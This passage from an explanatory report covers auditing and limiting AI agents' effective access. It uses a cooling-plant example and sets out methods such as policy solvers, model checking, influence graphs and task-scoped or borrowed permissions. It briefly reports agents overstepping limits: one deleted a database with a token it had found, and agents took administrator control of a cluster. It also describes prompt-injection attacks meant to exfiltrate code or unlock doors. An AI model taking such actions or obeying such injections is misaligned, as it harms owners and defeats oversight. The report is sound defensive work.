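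M's permission to read the controller's measurements is not part of the path, but a reviewer might study it closely because it is the only entry that names both M and the controller.

The auditor could also search backwards from a critical system, such as the controller. The deployment service can write to the controller and acts on merged files, and M can change some of those files without a person's approval. This is often quicker than searching forwards from every agent, and it finds people and programs that nobody thought to investigate.

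To test the path, the auditor makes a copy of the repository and connects a copy of the deployment service to a spare controller that runs no equipment. The auditor then uses a test identity with M's permissions to propose an edit that raises a setpoint from 22 to 23 degrees. If the setpoint on the spare controller changes to 23 without anyone's approval, the path exists.

If the controller stays at 22, the auditor has to find out why before ruling out the path. The automatic tests might reject any change of more than half a degree, in which case M could still raise the temperature through several small edits. The copy might also have different merge rules from the real repository.

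People can do these steps by hand for one agent and one plant, but an organisation with thousands of principals needs software for at least some of them.

### Turning policies into logic

Working out direct access is harder than it looks, because policies can contain wildcards, conditions and denials that overlap. Amazon's tool for this is Zelkova, which translates a policy into a logical formula. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how it works. Let *p* be the principal making a request, *a* the action and *r* the resource. Each statement in the policy becomes a condition on these three values. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the conditions of the statements that allow access, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on those of the statements that deny it, the policy allows a request when

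(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or …) and not (*D*₁ or *D*₂ or …)

A program called a solver then looks for values of *p*, *a* and *r* that make the formula true. To find out whether students can read an exam's answers, Zelkova adds the conditions "*p* is a student" and "*r* is the answer file". If the solver proves that no values satisfy both the formula and these conditions, no such request can succeed. There are far too many possible requests to establish this by trying them one by one.

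Backes and colleagues give the example of a university policy that lets everyone read everything in a course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The exception applies only to users that the system recognises as students, so anyone else in the world can read the answers, including a student who uses a private account.

In another example, a message queue's policy seems to accept messages from only one source, but it uses an operator that checks the source only if the request includes one. Anybody can therefore send messages by leaving out the source. A reviewer, or a simple program that searches for dangerous words, could easily miss this.

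Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. If it can't interpret part of a policy or runs out of time, it returns "unknown". An auditor should treat that answer as possible access until someone has checked.

Zelkova was built to analyse one policy at a time, and combining its answers can give the wrong result. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace, in account 111, that requests read access to photos stored in account 222. The photo store's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole and doesn't mention Ace. Ace's own policy allows it to read the photos. AWS grants the request because account 111 has passed its access on to Ace. Someone who checked only whether the photo store's policy allows Ace would wrongly conclude that Ace had no access.

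Amazon's newer tool handles this by checking the photo store's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. Barnett and colleagues compared the tool with the software that decides whether to allow AWS requests, using about 1,500 combinations of policies, and both gave the same answer every time. The tests also exposed two cases missing from AWS's public documentation, which AWS has since changed. Barnett and colleagues all work for Amazon and the decision software is secret, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

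The newer tool answers 99% of questions within 349 milliseconds. One of Amazon's security tools uses it to list every principal that can access sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. When the paper appeared, Amazon offered it only to its own teams.

Other organisations have built their own versions. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, explain that employees of Stedi, a software company, must be able to prove that Stedi's own accounts can never access customer data. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* describes a simplified copy of Zelkova, but argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of problem. Whether they are needed depends on the question. A quick scan is enough to find a role that can do everything, but it can't support Stedi's promise that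 its accounts can never access customer data.

If the formula accurately represents the policy, a solver will find all the direct access the policy grants, and only that access. Access Analyzer, AWS's product for customers, gives some false alarms by design, because it reports that a policy gives outsiders access whenever it can't fully determine whether it does. It can also take up to 30 minutes to examine a changed policy, and up to 24 hours after a change to certain organisation-wide policies, so a report that shows no outside access may be out of date.

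The larger problem is that a solver given only access policies misses control paths, including M's.

### Searching through changes to the policies

A principal that can edit permissions may need several steps to reach a particular outcome, and each step can change which steps are possible next. *Model checking* searches for such sequences. The user describes a system's possible states, the actions that move it between them, and an outcome to look for, and a program tries to find a series of actions that produces that outcome.

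Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, applied this method to AWS. In their example, an administrator role called `dept2/Admin` can manage every role whose name starts with `dept2/`, except itself. A storage area named `classified` allows only roles whose names start with `dept1/` to read its files, and its policy explicitly denies everyone else. Nevertheless, `dept2/Admin` can read the files in five steps:

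1. It creates a new role whose name starts with `dept2/`.
2. It gives the new role full control over storage.
3. It takes on the new role.
4. It deletes the storage area's policy, including the denial.
5. It reads the files.

The model checker finds the path because it counts deleting a policy as an available action. An auditor who treated the policies as fixed would miss it and conclude that the denial blocked `dept2/Admin`.

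The program looks for the shortest path first. It writes a formula that is true only if one action is enough to produce the outcome, and gives it to a solver. If there is no solution, it tries two actions, then three, and so on. A solution lists every action in the path, which is more useful to an administrator than a warning that a role is "risky". The user can start from a particular agent's credentials or leave the starting point open to have the program look for every principal that can reach the target.

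Real policies are too detailed for this to be practical without simplification. Shevrin and Margalit gave each policy three possible states: original, deleted, or rewritten to allow whatever the attacker wants. They included a fixed number of spare roles that an attacker could create. They assumed that any condition the model couldn't evaluate, such as a restriction on network addresses, would not stop the attacker.

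They tested the speed on a laptop, using data from a large financial institution. Within a single account of 200 to 700 resources, the program found planted paths of up to five steps in less than 40 seconds. Searching several accounts together for a planted two-step path took longer:

| Accounts searched | Time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 seconds |
| 10 | 63 seconds |
| 20 | 84 seconds |
| 40 | 149 seconds |
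| 80 | 389 seconds |

According to the paper's summary, the method handles tens of accounts in under a minute, but in these results it takes more than a minute for ten or more accounts. It takes six and a half minutes for 80 accounts, which is still fast enough for a nightly audit.

The institution's security engineers then used the program on systems that had not yet gone live. They asked 141 questions, such as which principals could read from a particular storage area. The program found at least one path for 99 of the questions and no path within ten steps for the other 42. About 60% of the paths had one step, meaning the principal already had direct access, which was sometimes intended. Only two paths had five steps.

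Shevrin and Margalit judged all the paths to be real and estimated that about half needed fixing. They counted every path of two or more steps as a problem, and these made up 40% of all paths. The other 10% were single-step paths, which means roughly one in six single-step paths was a mistake. Changing one policy was usually enough to remove most of the paths to a target.

One mistake was in a policy that somebody had apparently copied from another account, leaving the old account's number in several places. The policy was supposed to deny certain actions to a role, but the denial had no effect because the account number was wrong.

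The trial is good evidence that model checking finds problems in a real organisation before they cause harm. But it covered only one institution, and Shevrin worked for Citi, whose engineers supplied the data and took part. Nobody had a complete list of the paths, so the trial can't show how many the program missed.

The method misses paths that use an action outside the model, exceed the chosen length, or need more new roles than the model provides. It can also report false paths when it leaves out a network restriction that would have stopped the attacker. Security researchers keep finding new routes to greater access, and someone has to add each one to the model. An auditor could add "the deployment service applies a merged edit" as an action, but only after learning that the deployment service exists.

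### Searching an access graph

Searching a graph is simpler and usually faster. The auditor draws a point for every principal and resource, and an arrow wherever one can affect another. A program starts at M and follows the arrows, marking each point it reaches, until it finds no new ones. If it records how it reached each point, it can print the whole path. BloodHound is a well-known tool of this kind for Microsoft networks.

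An ordinary graph search finds M's path as long as the graph's points represent files and systems, because M's edit moves from one to the next. Some steps, such as using PassRole, require two permissions at once, so the graph needs a point for the combination. Without that point, the search finds false paths if each permission has its own arrow to the role's access, and misses real paths if the arrows are left out because neither permission is enough alone.

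The auditor must also choose how to treat denials. If the auditor leaves out every arrow that a denial currently blocks, the search misses `dept2/Admin`'s path to the classified files, because that path includes deleting the denial. If the auditor ignores denials, the search finds this path along with many that don't work. Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker's actions never interfere with one another, which makes the search easier. Shevrin and Margalit point out that AWS doesn't always fit this assumption, because a new policy can allow one thing and deny another. An attacker may have to give up some access before gaining more.

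For a first audit, it is usually better to ignore denials, because the auditor can test a false path and discard it but would have no reason to look for a missed one. If there are very many results, though, the auditor may never test the important ones. In that case, the auditor can use a model checker to examine the paths that lead to critical systems.

### Parisel's influence graph

AI agents can also affect one another without sharing a role or credential. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes finding these connections with a graph in which each point is an agent.

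An arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* requires a *meeting*. The two agents meet if *U* can write to something that *V* can read, such as a task queue or OpenAI's shared package service. They also meet if they can send each other messages, and Parisel then assumes that influence can run both ways. Even if one agent only replies to the other's instructions, its replies can contain a prompt injection.

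A company with many agents may have too many meetings to review, so Parisel keeps only those that connect distant parts of the organisation. For two different resources *a* and *b*, the distance is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* / (2 × 4ᴰ)

*D* is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources. It is 0 if only the whole company contains both, 1 if they share a division, and higher for smaller units. *F* lies between 1 and 2 and increases with the sensitivity of the resources. The distance from a resource to itself is zero.

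If *U* and *V* interact through a shared resource, the *influence potential* from *U* to *V* is the greatest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. For agents that can message each other, the calculation includes everything either agent can do. The graph contains an arrow from *U* to *V* if the potential is at least *θ*, a threshold the organisation chooses.

Parisel's invented company has ten agents and five meetings. In one meeting, a requesting agent sends evidence to an approving agent. The requesting agent can also write a financial report, and the approving agent can read an engineering policy. Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, so *D* is 1. With *F* at 1.75, the potential is 1.75 / 8, or about 0.22. Parisel sets the threshold at exactly this value, so the arrow stays.

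The approving agent's decision returns through another queue. Here all the resources involved belong to one small unit within Finance, so *D* is 3 and the potential is only about 0.014. The graph omits this arrow, even though the meeting is real.

The graph can also reveal a problem with approvals. Once an auditor records which agents can approve access to which resources, the method flags any agent that can influence the one approving its own access. A list of permissions would omit the requesting agent's influence and show only that one agent asks and another approves, which looks like a proper separation of duties.

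Parisel defines an agent's *effective autonomy* as everything that it and the agents it can reach through arrows can do. This is an estimate of exposure, not proof that the agent can command the others. If a calendar agent writes to a queue that a payroll agent reads, the calendar agent's effective autonomy may include paying salaries, even if the payroll agent uses the queue only to check for public holidays. Longer paths are even less certain. One agent may influence a second through a shared file, and the second may influence a third through a queue, without anything from the file entering the queue. Parisel says the influence potential is not "evidence of direct data flow, provenance, command authority, or realized execution".

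The method can also miss control paths. In the cooling plant example, suppose the auditor treats the deployment service as an agent. M writes only to the settings repository, and the deployment service reads only from it. The distance from the repository to itself is zero, so M's influence potential is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the arrow. The potential depends on what the deployment service can read, but not on its ability to write to the controller. Setting the threshold to zero would restore the arrow but also keep every other meeting in the organisation.

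Parisel notes that the model also leaves out time and the order of events, and measures sensitivity only by secrecy and integrity, not physical safety. No trial of the model in a real organisation has been published. For now, the list of meetings is more useful to an auditor than the threshold, particularly where one of the agents can change a critical system.

### What every method can miss

An audit covers only the principals on its list. PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a token it had found during other work, and a search that began with the agent's assigned permissions would have missed that token. An auditor can look for keys in code, settings files and staff laptops, then get a list of currently accepted keys from each service. Any key on a service's list that is missing from the inventory needs an explanation. If a service can't provide a list, its logs may help identify keys,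 but only those that have been used.

Some systems don't let an auditor export their policies. An old industrial controller may have a single password that gives everyone full control, and an outside supplier may not disclose how its service decides what to do. Even AWS's own analyser doesn't report external access by AWS services or internal service accounts, and it has no information about the users and roles in another customer's account. Its analysis of internal access isn't available to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

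The auditor should record such gaps as unknown access, since a blank entry looks the same as denied access. If nobody can say what a supplier's program does, the cautious assumption is that anyone who can write to its inputs can make it do anything it is permitted to do. The auditor can remove the arrows based on this assumption when the supplier provides better information.

A path can also include people. Before June, if staff had copied settings from M to the controller without reading them, M would already have been able to change the temperature, and no access list would have shown it.

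Logs record what reviewers do in practice. If someone approves a 300-line edit four seconds after M proposes it, they probably haven't read it. The data centre could also submit a few deliberately wrong edits in a test copy and count how many the reviewers reject. A team that approves most of them isn't providing the protection the audit relies on.

Influence through ordinary text is the hardest kind to map. M might write a weekly report that another agent reads before ordering equipment. The report isn't a command, but a sentence in it could change what the other agent buys. If 30 agents read and write in the same chat channel, each can influence the other 29, which adds 870 arrows to the graph. Almost every agent then appears to control almost everything, and the graph no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. But if the auditor leaves those arrows out, the graph won't show where one agent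 could take control of another through prompt injection.

Neither choice works for a whole organisation, but an auditor can narrow the problem by starting with the agents that can change a critical system. For each agent, the auditor lists everyone who can put text in front of it, including strangers who can send it email or edit a web page it reads. The list shows where an attacker, or another agent's mistake, could enter, but not whether a particular message would succeed.

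## Checking changes and limiting access

By the time an auditor could find agent M's path to the cooling plant's temperature in July, the path had been open for a month. *Change-impact analysis* looks for such paths before a change takes effect. It computes what each principal can bring about with and without the change, and shows the reviewer the difference. If *E*(*p*) is the effective access of principal *p* today and *E*′(*p*) its effective access after the change, the reviewer sees two lists:

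gained: *E*′(*p*) \ *E*(*p*)

lost: *E*(*p*) \ *E*′(*p*)

The second list matters because a change can also remove access that somebody needs, such as an engineer's ability to override an agent.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a company that finds confidential information on its public website. An administrator edits the access-control policy, reloads the page and sees that the information is gone, but doesn't know what else the edit changed.

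Their tool, Margrave, turns each version of a policy into a diagram of yes-or-no questions about a request, such as "Is the user a student?" Each route through the questions ends in a decision. Margrave then merges the old and new diagrams, so that each route ends in a pair of decisions, one from each policy. A route that ends in "no permission before, permission now" shows new access. Margrave stores repeated branches only once, which usually keeps the diagrams small.

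In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy, and someone carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy allows and the old one didn't. Four involve final grades, which assistants were never supposed to handle. The administrator can spot the error without having written any rule about final grades. This is the method's main advantage, since organisations rarely have a complete list of what they want to forbid.

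The method is also fast. For a real program that manages academic conferences, Margrave took about two seconds to load the policy and two milliseconds to compute a difference. But the raw output was rows of ones and zeros, and the people who found the errors in the example had introduced them. The paper doesn't test whether an ordinary administrator would notice the errors.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a check of this kind and charges for each use. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that an administrator who edits a policy can check whether the new version allows anything the existing one doesn't. If it does, AWS highlights the statement responsible. Two related checks test whether a policy allows particular actions the customer has named, and whether it could give the public access to a resource.

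Teams can run these checks automatically. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), a developer submits an edited policy, and the deployment continues only if the policy meets the organisation's standards. In one of AWS's examples, a policy fails because it would let its holder stop and delete activity logs.

AWS's check for new access, *CheckNoNewAccess*, takes an existing policy, a new policy and the policy type. It has no input for what other programs do with a file. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, by Margrave's later developers, advise against analysing policies in isolation because policies "exist as companions to systems". The thesis *Margrave* describes a later version of Margrave that can compare several policies together and list every consequence of a seemingly innocent change.

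### Checking the cooling plant

Suppose the data centre had checked each of its four grants in two ways, by comparing versions of M's own policy and by recomputing the closure of the whole system:

| Grant | New in M's own policy | New for M in the combined system |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Read measurements | Read measurements |
| G2 | Propose edits | Propose edits |
| G3 | Nothing | Change a setpoint in the official settings without approval |
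| G4 | Nothing | Change the plant's temperature without approval |

In June, a check of M's policy passes because G4 doesn't change it. A check of the deployment service's policy reports new access to the controller, which is what the team building the service asked for. Both results are correct, but neither would make a reviewer think of M.

The team can add a rule for the combined system that no agent can change a setpoint without a person's approval. G4 fails this check, and the result shows the reviewer the path from M's edit through the automatic merge to the controller. The team could keep the deployment service but move the setpoints out of the alert-threshold files and require a person to merge changes to the new files. M could still correct thresholds without waiting for anyone.

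The rule must specify whether it covers only the setpoint on the controller or also the one in the official settings. M's access breaks the narrower rule in June, while G3 breaks the broader one in May, before the deployment service exists. The broader rule is safer because a file that isn't applied automatically now may control a machine a month later.

A list of differences and a rule catch different mistakes. Because G4 also gives new access to every employee who can get a setting merged, the full list could be long, and a rule picks out the entries that matter most. A rule can't catch a harmful outcome that nobody thought to forbid, but someone might still notice it in the list.

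The timing of the check matters too. Suppose two teams propose G3 and G4 in the same week, and each tests its change against the system as it stood in April. Both changes pass because neither completes the path alone, but together they complete it once the teams put both into effect. To prevent this, the organisation must check each change against a system that includes every change already approved, and repeat the check if it approves another change first.

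The team that builds the deployment service must also declare which files the service reads and what it does with them. If the team leaves this out, the combined check also passes.

### Who owns the rule

The team that runs M handles maintenance, and the other team handles deployment. Neither is responsible for the temperature, so the rule should belong to someone who is, such as the head of plant operations. That person knows which outcomes the plant can't tolerate, but needs the authority to block a change to the repository or the deployment service, which other teams run. Security staff can maintain the software that performs the check.

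Two recent proposals for controlling agents divide responsibility in similar ways. Parkinson and colleagues let an agent's owner decide how much access the agent may obtain, but the organisation's security function decides which combinations of access it may never hold. Parisel has a security policy owner choose the limits and record the reasons, and requires the analysis to be repeated whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. This requirement would have applied to both G3, which removed an approval step, and G4.

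The automated check is quick, but a team may wait days for the rule's owner to consider an exception. The organisation can shorten the wait by appointing a deputy and involving the owner or deputy only when a check fails. It should also have few such rules. A closure calculation can report paths that don't work in practice, and if harmless changes fail every week, teams will start treating exceptions as a formality. Each exception should have an expiry date, so that the owner has to reconsider it.

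### Limits that last between reviews

A check before each change doesn't remove access that has become unnecessary. The simplest remedy is to make every permission expire. If an agent receives one new permission a week and each lasts 30 days, it never holds more than five of them at once, whereas without expiry it would hold 52 after a year. Somebody then has to renew permissions to keep them, so any that are forgotten will expire.

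Expiry can interrupt a job that runs longer than expected. The agent or its owner can ask for a renewal in advance, but if someone grants the renewal automatically every month, the access is effectively permanent.

Each agent also needs its own identity. If three agents share an account, an administrator can't let one agent's access expire without affecting the other two, and a check can't identify which agent would gain from a change.

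A fixed upper limit on permissions, such as AWS's permissions boundary, stops later grants from giving an agent access beyond that limit, however good the reasons for them seem. But these limits usually apply only to direct access, so G4 would not have broken a limit that forbade M to write to the controller.

Finally, agents should not be able to change their own permissions, even indirectly. If the repository's merge rules were in a file that merged automatically, M could propose an edit to that file and widen G3 by itself. An agent could also widen its own permissions if it had the right to approve access requests, assign roles, or edit the rules that the checking software enforces. The data centre could add a second rule to its combined check, requiring a person's approval before any agent changes a policy that governs it.

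### Computing a grant for each task

Organisations usually assign permissions by role because setting an employee's access for every task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and estimate what access the task needs. In September 2026, Noyan tested this idea in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*.

In Noyan's design, an agent gets a permission only if three layers all allow it:

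- a fixed ceiling for each department
- a classifier, a small language model trained to predict which permissions a task description calls for
- a set of prohibited combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work requires both

The classifier learned from 500 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, and Noyan tested the system on another 100 tasks. Each permission had a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had a total score of 31.

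Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this weighted access, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. On average, about 4.9 of the original 31 units remained, of which only about half a unit was unnecessary.

The result looks slightly better than it is because the starting point gives every agent every permission, which few organisations do. Compared with the department ceilings, which are closer to normal practice, the classifier still made a large reduction, removing 78.3% of the remaining permissions.

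But the score also increases when the system removes permissions that a task needs, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The full system refused at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they need, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) should be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

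A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made different mistakes under the same main settings:

| | Small trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks refused a needed permission | 21% | 11% |

An organisation therefore has to choose between more excess access and more interrupted work. Noyan traces much of the remaining excess to permissions that are too coarse. For example, the permission to read databases covers both harmless and confidential data, so no classifier can separate the two.

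The prohibited combinations removed nothing further, because the classifier never granted one. To see whether they would help if an attacker got past the classifier, Noyan applied them to the department ceilings. They reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one half of a prohibited combination and lost it because the department also had the other half. A system that blocked access only when an agent tried to use both halves would avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan didn't test one.

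All the tasks were harmless, so the results don't show how the classifier performs under attack. Noyan expects it to grant too much access if someone tampers with the task description. The system also sets permissions before a task starts and doesn't handle tasks that need more as they proceed.

### Borrowing access for a few minutes

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed *elastic least privilege* for tasks of that kind. An agent normally holds a small set of permissions and borrows others for short periods, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. For each minute, the agent pays

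*m* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here *w* is the power of each borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has recently made many requests.

The multiplier *m* depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination of abilities. The main forbidden combination is reading untrusted material, seeing sensitive data and being able to change or send something outside. If the agent has one of these abilities, *m* is 1.5, and if it has two, *m* is 3. The system always refuses the third. It also keeps a record of what the agent has seen, so an agent that has read private data can't give up that access and then publish something in the same session.

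Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that repairs a program. The agent first borrows permission to read the code, then borrows permission to edit it once it has found the problem, and returns both when it finishes. This costs 93 units, and the agent can edit for only six minutes. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

In another example, a malicious message tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories, one after another, until the budget can't support a ninth. The system blocks its attempts to publish the code. The agent loses access to all eight repositories when the budget runs out, but by then it has had access to each for between 11 and 18 minutes, easily long enough to read them.

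These figures come from a short simulation with no real agents, and its settings were chosen to show how the idea works. Visible prices are meant to steer agents toward lower-priced permissions, but in the October experiment with privilege labels, labels alone mainly delayed most models' switch to a stronger tool. The expiry times and forbidden combinations would work even if an agent ignored the prices.

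They would work only for access the system tracks. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the program issuing permissions can measure only the permissions it has issued, while an agent may cause other effects through credentials stored in its tools or through other programs. For M, that program would charge for proposing an edit but have no information about the temperature.

The limits also interfere with legitimate work. A developer who wants an agent to move private code into a public project would need a special exception. An attacker could also use up the budget, leaving the agent unable to do its job.

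### Approvers who stop reading

Both proposals pass some decisions to people. If Noyan's error rate held for an agent with 1,000 tasks a day, the agent would lack a permission it needed for 230 of them. Someone who spent two minutes on each request would need seven hours and 40 minutes a day.

People who face that many requests may stop reading them. The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for its coding agent doesn't prove this, since most of those requests may have been reasonable. But if people approved requests at that rate regardless of content, they would also approve 93 of every 100 harmful ones.

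This also weakens the cooling plant's rule, because the combined check counts a person's approval as a barrier even if that person hasn't read the edit.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest combining related requests. In their example of the malicious message, the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories while the agent is supposed to be summarising public messages. That is easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. They also want the explanation for a request to come from the system's records, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's account of why it needs access. They have proposed, but not run, studies to test whether this helps people decide.

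An organisation could also ask people for approval less often, by letting agents make easily reversible changes on their own and saving people's attention for the rest. A person who receives three requests a day has time to open the files.

### Mandatory access control for agents

*Mandatory access control* enforces central rules that individual users and programs can't change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) applied it to agents. Their system, SEAgent, labels each tool, agent and database by how sensitive or trustworthy it is. It then records how information moves between them and blocks certain patterns.

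For example, suppose a user installs a web-search agent from an unknown supplier, and that agent tells the door-lock agent to open the front door. The door-lock agent has permission to open it, but SEAgent blocks the action because the instruction came from an untrusted agent and the tool for opening the door is sensitive.

In AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded with SEAgent in place. SEAgent also blocked every attack in a second test. In one test of ordinary tasks, it wrongly refused an action only twice. Both times, an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as untrusted, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

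These results depend on correct labels and on rules that Ji and colleagues wrote with the same kinds of attack in mind. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advised refusing by default. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them, but agents in other experiments did so after ordinary errors. When a rule requires the user's approval, the user can choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception.

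### Is least privilege enough?

Researchers disagree about whether an organisation needs limits on what permissions can do together, or only a stricter version of least privilege.

The strongest argument for least privilege is that many dangerous combinations of permissions include one that is too broad. M needed to correct alert thresholds but never to edit setpoints, which it could do only because both were in the same files. A permission limited to thresholds would have blocked the path without anyone having to model the deployment service. Granting access for each task also helps, because an agent that reads confidential documents in the morning and sends email in the afternoon doesn't need both permissions at once. This fits Noyan's results, where the rules against combinations had nothing left to remove once the classifier had narrowed each task's access.

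This approach is also easier to run, because a team can narrow its own agent's permissions without a map of every system in the organisation. An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, however capable or persuasive it is.

Some tasks, such as emailing summaries of confidential documents, need every permission in a dangerous combination. Any limit therefore has to apply to what the agent does with those permissions together.

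The argument is even stronger when there are several agents. Each may have only the access its task requires, yet one agent's output can influence what another does. An agent that cannot open a file may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Parisel therefore proposes *least autonomy*, which adds three requirements to ordinary access control. No agent's combined reach may span too much of the organisation, somebody must explicitly authorise any significant influence one agent has on another, and no group of agents may be able to get around an approval or a required separation between departments. In their review of agent authorisation, Surapani and colleagues also name limits on combined actions as one of two main unsolved problems.

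Part of the disagreement is about what "privilege" means. If it means the effects an agent can cause, as one reading of Saltzer and Schroeder suggests, least privilege already covers combinations of permissions. But in practice, organisations apply the principle to lists of permissions.

Limits on combinations of permissions seem necessary for at least a few critical outcomes. A narrower permission would have fixed the problem at the cooling plant, but in March nobody had a pressing reason to separate thresholds from setpoints, because a person still merged every edit and copied the settings by hand. The need became clear only when someone considered the later changes together. Noyan's result doesn't settle whether such limits are necessary either, because the test had no attackers and no agents influencing one another.

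Least privilege should still come first because it removes many paths with little effort and makes the remaining ones easier to analyse. Least autonomy has not been tested in the field, and trying to authorise every influence between agents in a large company could produce more approvals that nobody reads.

### Emergency access

A strict limit that normally protects equipment can do harm when something goes wrong. If the cooling fails at three in the morning and the only person who can approve a new setpoint is asleep, waiting for approval may help destroy the servers.

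The data centre could let M lower the temperature on its own within a range engineers have judged safe, and require approval for everything else. It also needs an emergency account that lets staff on duty act without waiting for approval. Access through this account should expire after about an hour, and each use should alert other people immediately and be reviewed the next day.

Agents should not be able to use the emergency account. If the account's password is in a file that M can read, M's effective access includes everything the account can do. The PocketOS agent used a token it found while doing other work, so an instruction not to use the account would be weak protection.

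### A stop that the agent can't alter

Staff may also need to stop an agent that is interfering with their other controls, whether by mistake or because of an attack. The stop must therefore not depend on anything the agent can change. Let *D* be everything the stop needs in order to work, including alarms, accounts, network connections and settings, and let *W*(*a*) be everything that agent *a* can alter, directly or through other systems. Then for every agent,

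*D* ∩ *W*(*a*) = ∅

An organisation can check this condition with the same calculation it uses for other rules. The cooling plant fails it because M can edit the alarm's threshold. A separate thermometer, with a threshold that someone sets by hand on the device, would fix this.

The danger extends beyond settings files. In July 2026, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters and could probably have disabled any stop control that ran only on that cluster.

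Stopping an agent also shouldn't require its cooperation. A message telling M to stop works only if M reads and follows it. In the elastic proposal, the program that issues permissions withdraws them whatever the agent does. Parkinson and colleagues warn that withdrawal isn't instant, because other systems may keep copies of old tokens and requests already sent will still go through.

For M, the stop must also block the deployment service from writing to the controller, in case an edit has already merged. This block also cuts off the normal route for corrections, so staff need a way to set the temperature by hand at the controller.

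Staff should practise blocking the deployment service and switching to manual control, and time how long it takes. In the earlier example, with the alarm working as intended, they had five minutes to spare before the heat damaged the servers. If these steps took ten minutes, they would be too late.
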